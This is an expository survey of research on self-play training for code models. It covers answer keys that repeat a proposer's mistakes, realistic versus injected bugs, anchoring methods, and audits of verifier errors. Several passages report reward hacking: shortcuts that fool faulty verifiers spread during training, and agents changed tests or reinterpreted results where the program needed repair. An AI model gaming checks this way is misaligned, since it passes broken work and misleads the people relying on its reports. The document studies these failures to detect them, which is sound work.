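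The researchers expected to identify neighbours by comparing keys, since the two readings agree when the limit is absent. But the keys also agreed on the rewritten tasks, and one run trained on 54 to 88 of these per round. After three rounds, the two runs with these requests scored only 14% and 10% on diagnostic questions. Neither run contained any genuine neighbours, so the results don't show whether genuine neighbours would help. Checking that the limit was absent from each task (`n not in xs`) would have caught the problem immediately.

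### Execution did correct beliefs about Python

Running the proposer's code worked much better for mistakes about Python itself. A proposer may expect `round(54.5)` to return 55, but Python returns 54 regardless, and that output becomes the key. The table shows how often the solver's answers followed each false belief on diagnostic questions after three rounds, in two runs:

| Source of the key | Rounding | Division |
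|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61%, 62% | 41%, 42% |
| Output of the program | 4%, 4% | 10%, 6% |
| Proposer's prediction, kept only if the output agrees | 16%, 19% | 5%, 17% |
| Proposer's prediction, unchecked | 67%, 42% | 36%, 23% |
| No relevant tasks | 37%, 56% | 33%, 39% |

Execution corrects mistakes about what code does, as long as the proposer writes relevant tasks and the solver sometimes answers them correctly. It doesn't help when the code itself is based on a misreading.

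These corrections had side effects too. Some trained models answered 9 for `-90 % 9`, which is 0. On questions of this type, the models trained with execution gave the divisor as the answer 29% to 38% of the time, up from 10% before training. One control run also rose to 19%, so the corrective tasks were not the only cause. An unrelated error, that Python can convert the text "3.0" directly to an integer, became more common in every version of this half of the experiment.

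The experiment used one small model and two runs per condition, and results varied widely between runs. The planted mistakes also followed fixed templates. The percentages may not carry over to larger systems, but the three gates apply wherever a solver learns from its own successful attempts.

### Tests written after the code repeat its faults

Models without planted beliefs also copy mistakes from code into tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for three Python benchmarks. They favoured subtle faults by excluding programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty programs, and a fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program but passed on a correct one.

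Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. When the model wrote the tests later in the same conversation as the faulty code, they detected about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't remove the effect.

Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained the gap. Some of the weaker test suites were larger and ran the faulty part of the program more often, but they expected the wrong output. Once the models had seen the code, adding the task description improved detection by only 1.9 points on average. The models apparently relied on the code even when they also had the description.

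A builder can apply this result with little extra work by having the model write the verifier in a fresh conversation that includes the instruction but not the reference solution. This keeps the model from copying the solution's mistakes into the verifier. However, the model may still misread the instruction the same way both times, and even the better tests missed three-quarters of the faults.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* found the same problem in engineering simulations. Of the 249 incorrect programs that coding agents submitted after checking them, 71 (28.5%) involved an error shared by the program and its checks, or an untested assumption. In one, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation to calculate the expected results. The program passed Kimi K3's own tests but failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

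Tests that covered too few situations were more common than shared errors, appearing in 73.1% of cases, though a case could have several weaknesses. In 12%, the agent changed a test or reinterpreted its result when it should have repaired the program. These are shares of failed submissions, so they don't show how often agents make such errors overall. The labels also involve judgement. Three models classified each of the 249 cases, and a fourth decided the 145 on which they disagreed.

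### CoSPlay looks for agreement among many programs

Comparing many programs can sometimes expose a bad test without a known solution. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoSPlay*, have a model write 16 programs and 16 tests for one problem and run every program on every test. The method doesn't train the model. Instead, it repeats these steps for up to five rounds:

1. It replaces programs that fail every test.
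2. It rewrites the test that the fewest programs pass, leaving aside tests that none pass. Such a test may have been tailored to one wrong program.
3. It finds the test that the most programs pass, leaving aside tests that all pass, and asks the model to repair the programs that fail it.
4. It replaces tests that every program passes or every program fails, since they can't distinguish between programs.

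If several programs are still tied, the method runs them on new inputs and selects from the group whose outputs agree most.

Without access to the right answers, the method raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's tests that had correct answers from 14.6% to 78.3% across four benchmarks. The method's final program was correct on 33.2% of problems, compared with 22.1% when the model chose among 16 programs using its original tests.

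CoSPlay assumes that correct programs agree while wrong programs fail in different ways. When most programs share the same misreading, it favors the wrong answer. Suppose a task asks for the count of numbers at most n, but 14 of the 16 programs count numbers less than n. Only two programs pass a correct test, while 14 pass a test with the misread answer. CoSPlay would rewrite the correct test and then ask the model to "repair" the two correct programs.

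*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that errors in model-written code cluster closely, while human errors vary much more, which is a reason to expect some answer keys to repeat the proposer's mistakes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when a model is too weak for a problem, because passing more of the tests it writes then no longer indicates a better program.

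### How far a second model helps

One remedy is to have a different model write the key or the tests, and there is some evidence that this helps. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, GPT-6 Astra wrote programs while Claude Fable 5.1 wrote tests from the specification and decided when to submit. Fable could run the compiled program but could not read its source. The pair's estimated chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts at a task was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote the program in a single response. The pair could also run and revise code, so separating the two roles doesn't explain the whole gain. Six of the pair's 85 submissions were still wrong.

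Different models can make the same mistakes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared programs from 12 models on 224 problems. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and the share was higher on edge cases. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so rewording the prompt for one model is a poor substitute for using a different model.

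*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found similar overlap among 48 versions of one program, written with five agent tools in three languages. At least two versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty versions drew a circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them. Voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Using different models therefore helps, but their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if their failures were independent.

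Better models may not stop answer keys from repeating the proposer's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models more often gave the same answer when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. The studies measured different things, since two programs can fail the same test with different outputs. Identical wrong answers are the greater danger for an answer key, because a filter that compares keys will accept them.

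A filter that compares two models' answer keys lets through more wrong keys when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each misread 10% of specifications, they produce the same wrong key whenever they both misread one, and the filter keeps a task only if their keys agree. If the mistakes are independent, both models are wrong on 1% of tasks and both are right on 81%, so about 1.2% of the tasks that pass have a wrong key. If half of each model's mistakes are shared, both are wrong on 5% and both are right on 85%, so the figure rises to 5.6%.

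Requiring agreement also limits what training can correct. In Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, the proposer's key and a correct key differed on every "at most" task they audited, because every list contained the limit. A filter that discarded disagreements would have stopped those tasks from reinforcing the mistake, but it would also have removed every task that could correct it. Correcting the mistake requires a filter that can identify the right key.

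### Bringing in an outside reference

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses an outside reference to settle such disagreements. It trains one model to write programs and another to write tests that break them. Rewarding the two separately removes the incentive to write easy tests for one's own code. Each of the 9,688 training questions comes with a reference solution, and when a test states the wrong answer, the training code replaces it with that solution's output. A proposer that invents its own questions has no reference solution to use this way.

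Bug-injection systems can use existing code and tests as the answer key. People wrote these, so their mistakes are less likely to match the proposer's. The tests can still be too weak or too strict, and they cover only behaviour that somebody has already implemented. They also can't confirm that a new English description the proposer adds to the task is correct.

A human-written specification provides a reference for new behaviour. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for using one because models that review each other's code can share blind spots. Its evidence includes an industrial trial in which developers adopted far more of a reviewer's suggestions when the review used human-written specifications. Adoption is only indirect evidence that the suggestions were correct.

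Human-written wording can also be misread. The planted model got "at most n" wrong, even though the phrase is ordinary English. In the study by Ron and colleagues, a human-written specification left open how to compare certain angles, and several versions failed on those comparisons.

Worked examples are harder to misread. A person could state that the list [3, 7, 5, 7, 9] gives 4 for both n = 7 and n = 8. The n = 7 case exposes the "less than" mistake, and the n = 8 case exposes the overcounting that appeared after that mistake was corrected. Nobody can write such examples for every self-proposed task, but a builder could prepare them for recurring phrases, such as "at most", "between" and "k-th smallest", and run the proposer's programs on them. This catches only the misreadings that somebody thought to include.

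## Valid tasks that do not resemble real work

A task can have sound tests and a correct answer key and still be poor preparation for real work. In the invoice program, setting the tax rate to zero or returning the same number for every order breaks the total. Both are valid bugs, but a solver can find either by reading one line. A programmer is more likely to encounter a discount that is miscalculated only for orders in a second currency. Many edits to working code break a test, but few resemble the mistakes people make, and a filter that only runs tests cannot separate those few from the rest.

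### How injected bugs differ from real ones

*SWE-Lego* (2026) trained on a mixture of real and synthetic repair tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4 sort them by type. The most common types were:

| Type of bug | Real tasks | Synthetic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic or condition | 29.9% | 49.4% |
| Mismatch with a function's interface | 26.6% | 12.8% |
| Faulty input checks or boundary handling | 16.1% | 5.9% |
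| Missing import, name or attribute | 8.3% | 19.3% |

A solver trained only on the synthetic tasks would practise input checks about a third as often as the real tasks require them. *SWE-Lego* treats the two sources as complementary because the synthetic tasks include some faults that are rare in the real ones.

Synthetic bugs can also be easier to spot. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of hardware code, twelve models reviewed the same designs with two kinds of bug. They missed 28 of 504 bugs that a model had made while writing a design, but only 9 of 504 that came from a single deliberate change.

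Choosing harder bugs doesn't necessarily help. *BuggyMLE* trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair machine learning code. Training on bugs of every difficulty raised the model's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, but training on only easy bugs or only hard ones lowered it below the untrained model's score. *RXSynth* (2026) cites earlier work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which synthetic bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones could outperform a larger unfiltered set.

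### Plain self-play and distribution drift

The mismatch can grow when the proposer is also learning. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi and colleagues trained a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model both to plant and to repair bugs in short Python functions. The proposer starts from a correct program and may edit it in any way. A bug is valid if the program still executes and fails at least one test. The solver sees the task description, the buggy program and the test output, and makes four repair attempts.

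The solver earns the usual 1 or 0 for each attempt. The proposer earns −1 for an invalid bug, −0.2 for a bug that the solver repairs in none or all of its attempts, and 1 for any other bug. Neither reward depends on whether anyone would make such a mistake in practice.

To measure the effect, Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench, which keeps the programming tasks and tests fixed and changes only the buggy program. The bugs come from four sources:

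- **Human:** Annotators made one to four small edits to a correct program.
- **Human-edited:** GPT-5 mini wrote an incorrect program, and annotators then edited it while keeping it incorrect.
- **Qwen-7B:** This small model tried to solve the task and failed.
- **gpt-oss-20b:** This stronger model tried to solve the task and failed.

Choi and colleagues trained on 900 tasks and tested on 127 others. During training, the solver got better at repairing bugs from a fixed version of the proposer. Its scores on BugSourceBench rose and then fell, with the largest drops on the two sources that involved people. The researchers call this distribution drift, meaning that the proposer's bugs move away from the kinds that people meet and the solver adapts to the proposer's bugs.

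The percentages of bugs that each model repaired were:

| Model | Human | Human-edited | Qwen-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Plain self-play | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Anchored Self-Play | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

According to the paper's summary, plain self-play improved on model-made bugs and got worse on human ones. The table doesn't show that decline because it reports only one stage of each run, which the researchers chose by testing on 81 further tasks with bugs from all four sources. At that stage, plain self-play still did better than the untrained model on human bugs. Stopping training early can therefore avoid some of the decline, but a builder would need to already have realistic bugs to test on to know when to stop.

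The size of the decline is uncertain. With a DeepSeek model, plain self-play lost 0.8 points on each of the two sources that involved people, or about one task in 127. In a separate comparison with the Qwen model, plain self-play repaired only 31.7% of human bugs, far below the untrained model. The paper doesn't explain why this was so much worse than the 63.7% in the table. Plain self-play did no better in that comparison when the proposer and solver used separate networks, so sharing a network is not the main cause of the drift.

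The bugs written by humans are also an imperfect proxy for real ones, because the annotators planted them on request, much as a proposer does, rather than making them by accident while writing software.

### Two anchors

Anchored Self-Play adds a pool of 900 reference bugs from training tasks, with equal numbers from each of the four sources.

One anchor rewards the proposer for bugs that resemble the reference bugs. A separate model turns each edit into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar edits get similar lists. The training code averages the new bug's similarity to its five nearest reference bugs and subtracts a running average of the proposer's recent scores. It then multiplies the result by 0.2 and adds it to the proposer's reward. The proposer therefore gains from this term only when the new bug is closer to the reference bugs than its recent bugs were on average.

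The other anchor gives the solver some reference bugs to repair instead of the proposer's. Only the solver learns from these, because the proposer did not write them. When Choi and colleagues also trained the proposer on them, the average score fell from 36.1% to 33.6%.

Anchoring raised the average by 7.0 points over plain self-play. The gain was 11 points on the two model-made sources and 3.4 on the two that involved people. On bugs made entirely by people, it was only 1.3 points, or about two tasks. The anchors worked much better together than separately. Mixing in reference bugs alone gave an average of 29.5%, and the similarity reward alone gave 30.9%.

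The reference bugs come from the same sources as the test bugs, so some of the improvement could come from practice on the kinds of bugs those sources produce. Practice alone doesn't explain the improvement, because a solver that trained on the reference bugs and on bugs from a frozen proposer averaged only 27.9%. The advantage was much smaller on DebugBench, an outside set of 1,340 buggy Python programs, where Anchored Self-Play scored 60.3%, compared with 58.7% for plain self-play and 55.0% for the untrained model.

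The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, limiting the proposer to a fixed set of code changes, but the solver then did worse than the untrained model on three of the four sources.

### Bugs that a model makes by accident

A builder can also get bugs without asking for them. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 add new features to 128 Python repositories while trying to preserve what already worked. If the new code broke an existing test, they kept the result as a repair task. They call this method FeatAdd, and they compared it with asking the model to plant bugs on purpose.

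Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4% of the accidental bugs, compared with 54.6% of the deliberate ones and 65.9% of those in SWE-smith. The accidental bugs were also spread more evenly across types, similar to the mix in real projects. The deliberate bugs mostly involved shared or wrongly updated data, but the prompt had suggested those faults, so this comparison probably makes deliberate bugs look narrower than they have to be.

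Accidental bugs are unrealistic in some respects. The average change touched 4.2 files and added 416 lines, compared with 1.2 files and about six lines in SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference is the new feature, which the solver has to read to find the bug.

To compare the bugs as training data, Sonwane and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,600 successful repairs from existing datasets, and then on about 1,200 more from one source:

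| Additional repairs | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Deliberate bugs | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| Reversed human changes | 50.7% |
| FeatAdd | 51.9% |

The accidental bugs gave the largest gain, but their lead over reversed human changes was only 1.2 points, or about six problems. Training a 14-billion-parameter model to imitate the same kind of repairs lowered its score from 41.1% to 40.4%, while reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs raised it to 42.2%. The advantage may therefore depend on the model and the training method.

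This approach also depends on the model making mistakes, so Sonwane and colleagues expect it to become less effective if the model stops breaking tests. They suggest letting the weaker model in training write the features instead. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that FeatAdd bugs looked realistic to software engineers but that the method often failed to produce a usable bug.

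Chen and colleagues instead trained a 9-billion-parameter model to turn correct code into buggy code, using 13,407 real fixes in reverse. The better of their two versions produced a usable bug for 94.0% of the code locations they tried. Three engineers compared its bugs with real ones from the same code and, in 61.2% of cases, judged the synthetic bug more likely to occur. Since the real bugs had all occurred, this result reflects how plausible the bugs looked to the engineers, not how often such bugs occur.

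### Steering towards hard real problems

Another way to keep a proposer writing useful tasks is to show it problems the solver should eventually be able to solve. *GASP* starts with 601 programming contest problems and keeps the 146 that remained unsolved throughout several training runs, with 100 attempts at each check. It calls these problems goalposts.

The proposer is given one goalpost task and writes an easier version, which must have a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.7. It is then given only this easier task and writes a harder one, which must have a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.5. Hiding the goalpost at this step stops the proposer from copying its surface details. In one example, the goalpost task is to find how far a man in iron armour can move through a grid of magnets. The easier task is to find the largest connected open area in a maze, and the harder one adds diagonal connections.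 The system also rejects tasks nearly identical to earlier ones, which prevents some of the narrowing in the range of tasks that a solve-rate reward allows.

The test set was 216 later problems. The table shows the average share solved on a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 20 attempts:

| Training | One attempt | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 29.7% |
| Absolute Zero | 17.5% | 31.2% |
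| *GASP* | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the real problems | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| Both of the last two | 19.9% | 34.5% |

The lead over Absolute Zero with 20 attempts is about five problems. The researchers also used the test problems to choose the best stage of each of their own runs, which makes those scores somewhat too high. The results on the 146 goalposts are more distinctive evidence. Across three runs, the trained models solved 11 of them at least once, while the published Absolute Zero model solved none. However, a problem solved at one stage was often unsolved at the next.

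*GASP* doesn't check whether the intermediate tasks lead towards the goalpost. The proposer often borrowed the original problem's story without its underlying idea, or made a task harder by adding constraints.

### Comparing gradients

A solver can learn more from an odd-looking task than from one that resembles real work. *CompassPlay* therefore ignores appearance and estimates whether training on a task would also help the solver with a set of trusted problems.

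The estimate uses gradients. A model's loss on a problem measures how unlikely the model finds the correct solution, so a lower loss is better. The gradient of the loss has one number for each of the model's weights, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights in the opposite direction. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the average gradient on the trusted problems and their known solutions. Call it g_ref.
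2. Compute the gradient on the proposed task and its correct answer. Call it g.
3. Suppose training takes one small step of size η on the proposed task. The weights change by −ηg, and the loss on the trusted problems falls by approximately η(g · g_ref). The dot product g · g_ref multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results.
4. Divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. The result is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

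The cosine is the proposer's reward, provided that the solver succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. For a model with only two weights and g_ref = (3, 4), four tasks might compare as follows:

| Task gradient g | Dot product | Cosine | Effect on the trusted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | Helps |
| (20, 0) | 60 | 0.60 | Helps |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | None |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 | Harms |

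The second task has the largest dot product because its gradient is long, even though the first task's gradient is closer to the right direction. A proposer rewarded with the dot product could therefore score well by writing tasks with long gradients. In a single pair of runs, final results were 2.3 points higher on coding and 3.0 points higher on mathematics with the cosine than with the dot product.

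The estimate is approximate because it holds only for a very small step and assumes that the solver imitates the correct answer, when the solver is actually trained with reinforcement learning.

In the coding experiment, the trusted set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions. Over three runs, the method scored 58.4% on coding and 50.4% on mathematics, while Absolute Zero's solve-rate reward scored 56.9% and 47.7%. The paper describes mathematics as outside the training domain. That is true of the practice tasks, but the reward steered the proposer towards mathematics. The mathematics scores also varied by 2.9 points between runs, about as much as the 2.7-point gain.

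Computing the gradients made each training step take 37% longer. After 60 hours of GPU time each, the two methods had almost equal scores. After 69 hours, the gradient reward led by about one point on coding and 0.7 points on mathematics.

The proposer's prompt must not include the trusted problems. In the Lean experiment, the proposer learned to copy the problem it saw. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced near-copies to below 0.5%. Xiao and colleagues use a similar gradient reward for repository bugs, and they acknowledge that this reward depends on how well the trusted tasks represent the intended work.

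### How much human data comes back

Self-proposal was meant to remove the need for human-made tasks, and each of these remedies brings back some outside material:

| Method | Outside material |
|---|---|
| *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* | 900 reference bugs, half of them made or edited by people, plus tasks with tests |
| *BugPilot* | 128 repositories with tests, and a strong commercial model |
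| *GASP* | 601 contest problems with tests, which it needs to find the 146 goalposts |
| *CompassPlay* | 32 mathematics problems with solutions |

The amounts of human data vary widely. *GASP* saves little, because anyone who has the 601 problems can train on them directly and do about as well. It is more useful as an addition to that training. Almost any builder, however, could obtain 32 solved problems.

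Anchored Self-Play improved with as few as 50 reference bugs, some of which can be made without people. A pool of only model-made bugs gave an average of 32.0%, a gain of 2.9 points compared with 7.0 for the full pool. Collecting such bugs requires only a model, existing tasks and their tests. A pool of only human bugs gave the best score on human bugs, 67.5%. Someone therefore has to choose the references, and that choice determines which kinds of bug the solver gets better at.

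### Why self-play can still beat human data

Self-play SWE-RL used no reference bugs, yet it outperformed training on human-written issues and tests throughout the run, which is good evidence that self-play does not need such anchors. Several differences could explain why Wei and colleagues saw steady improvement while Choi and colleagues saw drift.

The most important difference is probably the material. Self-play SWE-RL draws its bugs from large projects, their past changes and the solver's own failed repairs. For the short functions, the proposer had only a correct program and a request for subtle bugs. Self-play SWE-RL therefore avoids the work of preparing tasks, but it too depends on code, tests and project histories that people wrote.

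Wei and colleagues compared self-play with human data, while Choi and colleagues tracked performance on different kinds of bug during training. Self-play could beat a human dataset overall and still get worse on some kinds of bug, which a single benchmark score would not show. The studies also used models of different sizes, one with 32 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion.

Xiao and colleagues later ran adapted versions of Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL on repository tasks. Over three rounds, the Absolute Zero version scored 44.2%, 45.0% and 44.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while Self-play SWE-RL rose from 44.2% to 45.8% and then 47.0%. The Absolute Zero version's drop from 45.0% to 44.4% is only three problems, but the gap between the two methods fits the idea that how a system makes its bugs matters.

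In experiments by Liang and colleagues, Self-play SWE-RL scored 29.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, slightly below the 30.8% of a model that imitated a stronger model's repairs on more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks. The order reversed on a separate set of command-line tasks, where the self-play model rose from 11.0% to 13.1% and the imitating model fell to 9.8%. These differences are close to the variation between evaluation runs, so they don't show which kind of training transfers better. A more direct test would be to score a Self-play SWE-RL solver on each kind of real bug at regular intervals during training.

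## Measuring what a filter lets through and what it wrongly rejects

A benchmark score can rise even when a filter admits bad tasks or discards good ones, so a builder has to measure the filter's errors directly. An audit compares the filter's decisions and the verifier's marks with labels from an outside source, either a person or an oracle. An oracle is a more trustworthy check, such as a much larger test suite, that is impractical to run on every task.

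### An audit step by step

1. Freeze the proposer, solver and filter, and save every proposal with the result of each check.
2. Draw a random sample of admitted tasks and a separate random sample of the tasks that each check rejected.
3. Label each task as good or bad without looking at the filter's decision.
4. Have the current solver attempt the sampled tasks, including rejected ones whose verifier still runs.
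5. Label each attempt as right or wrong before looking at the verifier's mark.
6. Compare the labels with the filter's decisions and the verifier's marks.

Sampling admitted and rejected tasks separately matters because many filters reject most proposals. The filter in Self-Challenging agents kept 5.2% of proposals, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about five admitted tasks.

Suppose a filter receives 10,000 proposals and admits 1,500. The builder labels 50 rejected tasks for each check:

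| Check | Tasks rejected | Good tasks among the 50 | Estimated good tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs | 3,000 | 1 | 60 |
| Two runs agree | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| The verifier accepts the reference solution | 4,000 | 5 | 400 |
| The verifier rejects the failure cases | 1,000 | 15 | 300 |

The failure-case check has the highest share of wrong rejections, at 30%, but the reference-solution check rejects more good tasks because it rejects four times as many tasks overall. The filter rejects about 860 good tasks in total. If 45 of 50 sampled admitted tasks are good, it admits about 1,350 good tasks, so it rejects 39% of the good tasks it receives.

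If a filter stops at the first failed check, its builder can't tell how much each check contributes. The builder can find out by running every check on a random few percent of proposals, even after one fails. When only one check rejects a bad task, that task would enter training if the check were removed. For each false positive in an admitted task, the builder should record which check should have caught the fault.

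### Rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose the solver makes 300 attempts, of which 60 are correct and 240 are wrong. The verifier accepts 54 of the correct attempts and 12 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 12 of 240 wrong attempts | 5% |
| False-negative rate | 6 of 60 correct attempts | 10% |
| Share of rewarded attempts that are wrong | 12 of 66 rewarded attempts | 18% |

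Reporting only the 5% makes the training data look cleaner than it is. The 18% depends on both the solver and the verifier, so it changes as the solver improves.

The oracle can be wrong too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used a larger test suite to flag programs as wrongly rewarded, then reviewed all 2,821 flagged programs from one model family. Only 47.6% were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The share was 68.8% under an early version of the review rules, but fell as the review uncovered more faults in the tests. Someone should therefore read a sample of the disagreements before counting them as errors.

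Cai and colleagues estimate false negatives during training with an appeals process, in which a second verifier re-examines rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, sending about 10% of the rejections to a small model is enough.

### How many labels an audit needs

When Zhou and colleagues labelled 50 attempts by hand, they found no false positives. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of finding none in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

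`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

For n = 50, the limit is 5.8%. For larger samples, it is close to 3/n. Finding even one error raises the number of labels needed:

| Upper limit on the error rate | Labels needed if none is an error | Labels needed if one is an error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

These sample sizes count only cases in the group the rate describes. Establishing an upper bound of 1% on the false-positive rate takes 299 wrong attempts, so a solver that is right half the time must make about 600 attempts in all.

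Repeated attempts at one task add less information, because a weak test tends to make the same mistake each time. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between answer checkers' errors on eight attempts at the same question, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 304 labels from eight attempts at each of 38 tasks are worth about

`304 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 65`

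independent labels. If none is an error, the upper limit is about 4.5%, not 1%. One attempt at each of 299 tasks is a much better use of the same labelling time.

Confidence intervals should also allow for this. The 47.6% in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* has a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5% when the calculation resamples whole tasks. Treating all 2,821 programs as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 46% to 49%.

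### Why an audit before training can miss the problem

Training makes rewarded attempts more common, including incorrect ones. Suppose 10% of the solver's attempts are correct, 0.1% use a shortcut that the verifier wrongly accepts, and the rest earn no reward. An audit of 300 attempts would have a 74% chance of including no attempts that use the shortcut.

In a simplified model of training, each round multiplies the weight of each rewarded kind of attempt by a fixed factor, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If the factor is 2 for both correct attempts and the shortcut, after seven rounds 92.6% of attempts are correct and 0.9% use the shortcut. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is still 1%. But the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong attempts that are rewarded, has risen from 0.1% to 12% because training has removed most of the unrewarded wrong attempts.

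A shortcut can also spread faster than correct solutions, because one trick may earn reward on many tasks that each need a different solution. If the shortcut's weight quadruples each round while that of correct attempts doubles, the result is very different:

| Round | Rewarded | Correct | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 49.0% | 45.4% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 82.5% | 62.5% | 20.0% |
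| 7 | 97.0% | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 8.9% | 91.0% |

The reward keeps rising while true accuracy peaks and then collapses.

Real experiments have produced both outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that near-miss errors took over within about 50 steps. They also found that rare patterns that mostly appeared in wrong answers tended to become rarer, while those that went with correct answers could spread and cause training to level off.

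*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that the share of errors had not grown after two model families trained for 800 steps. This may be because the wrong programs did not share a trick. In the task that produced the most errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different.

In that setting, an audit before training helped find weak tests. The untrained model wrote 16 programs per task, and the audit measured how many passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs on tasks the audit had flagged failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of the errors.

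### When to audit again

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the solver's own attempts at the start and end of training. Self-play needs more frequent audits because the proposer keeps changing the tasks. Since a shortcut can take over within 50 steps, a reasonable schedule is to audit after 10 to 20 steps and at regular intervals after that. A builder should also audit again when:

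- the proposer's prompt, the filter or the verifier changes;
- the training reward rises but scores on trusted tasks do not;
- the share of proposals that one check rejects changes sharply.

These audits take less work if the builder has saved attempts to rerun against stronger tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, attempts from training exposed weak tests in 74 tasks where the first audit had found no problems.

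### How much verifier error training tolerated

*Rate or Fate?* trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and changed the verifier's marks at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. After two passes through the training data, the results were:

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
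| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model still improved when the verifier rejected 70% of correct programs. At the same J, false positives did more damage than false negatives.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found even less harm from one kind of noise. It trained Qwen3-8B on short Python exercises and reversed the test results for some groups, where a group is all the attempts at one task. The average score stayed within one point of training without noise when up to 20% of groups were reversed, and within about two points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points. The score dropped substantially at 40% and above.

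The arithmetic of GRPO helps to explain this tolerance. Reversing a whole group changes each advantage from A to −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

`(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A`

At p = 0.2, the average signal keeps its direction and 60% of its original strength. Errors that affected attempts separately did more harm. With 10% noise, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864 when the noise reversed all the results of individual attempts, and to 0.854 when it reversed individual test results. When a 4-billion-parameter model replaced the tests in judging the programs, the best score was 0.704, though that was a single run.

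*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that random flips are a poor model of real verifiers, because random noise changes each time a task comes up while a wrong answer key stays wrong. It used a model's own wrong answers as keys. Gupta and Joshi report that the average loss on five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

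*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used common wrong answers as answer keys, but found that Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. The two results are partly compatible, because a model can improve on its starting score and still finish below one trained on correct keys. A Llama model learned the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones, so the wrong keys barely affected its training reward.

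*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that weak tests had a 0.20-point effect on held-out scores, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75 points, so any harm there was small.

Errors that a model can trigger on purpose are harder to tolerate. Egashira and colleagues found that replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one on every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the harm in runs that would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing collapse required a correct verifier on every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the pattern that fooled the faulty verifier but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

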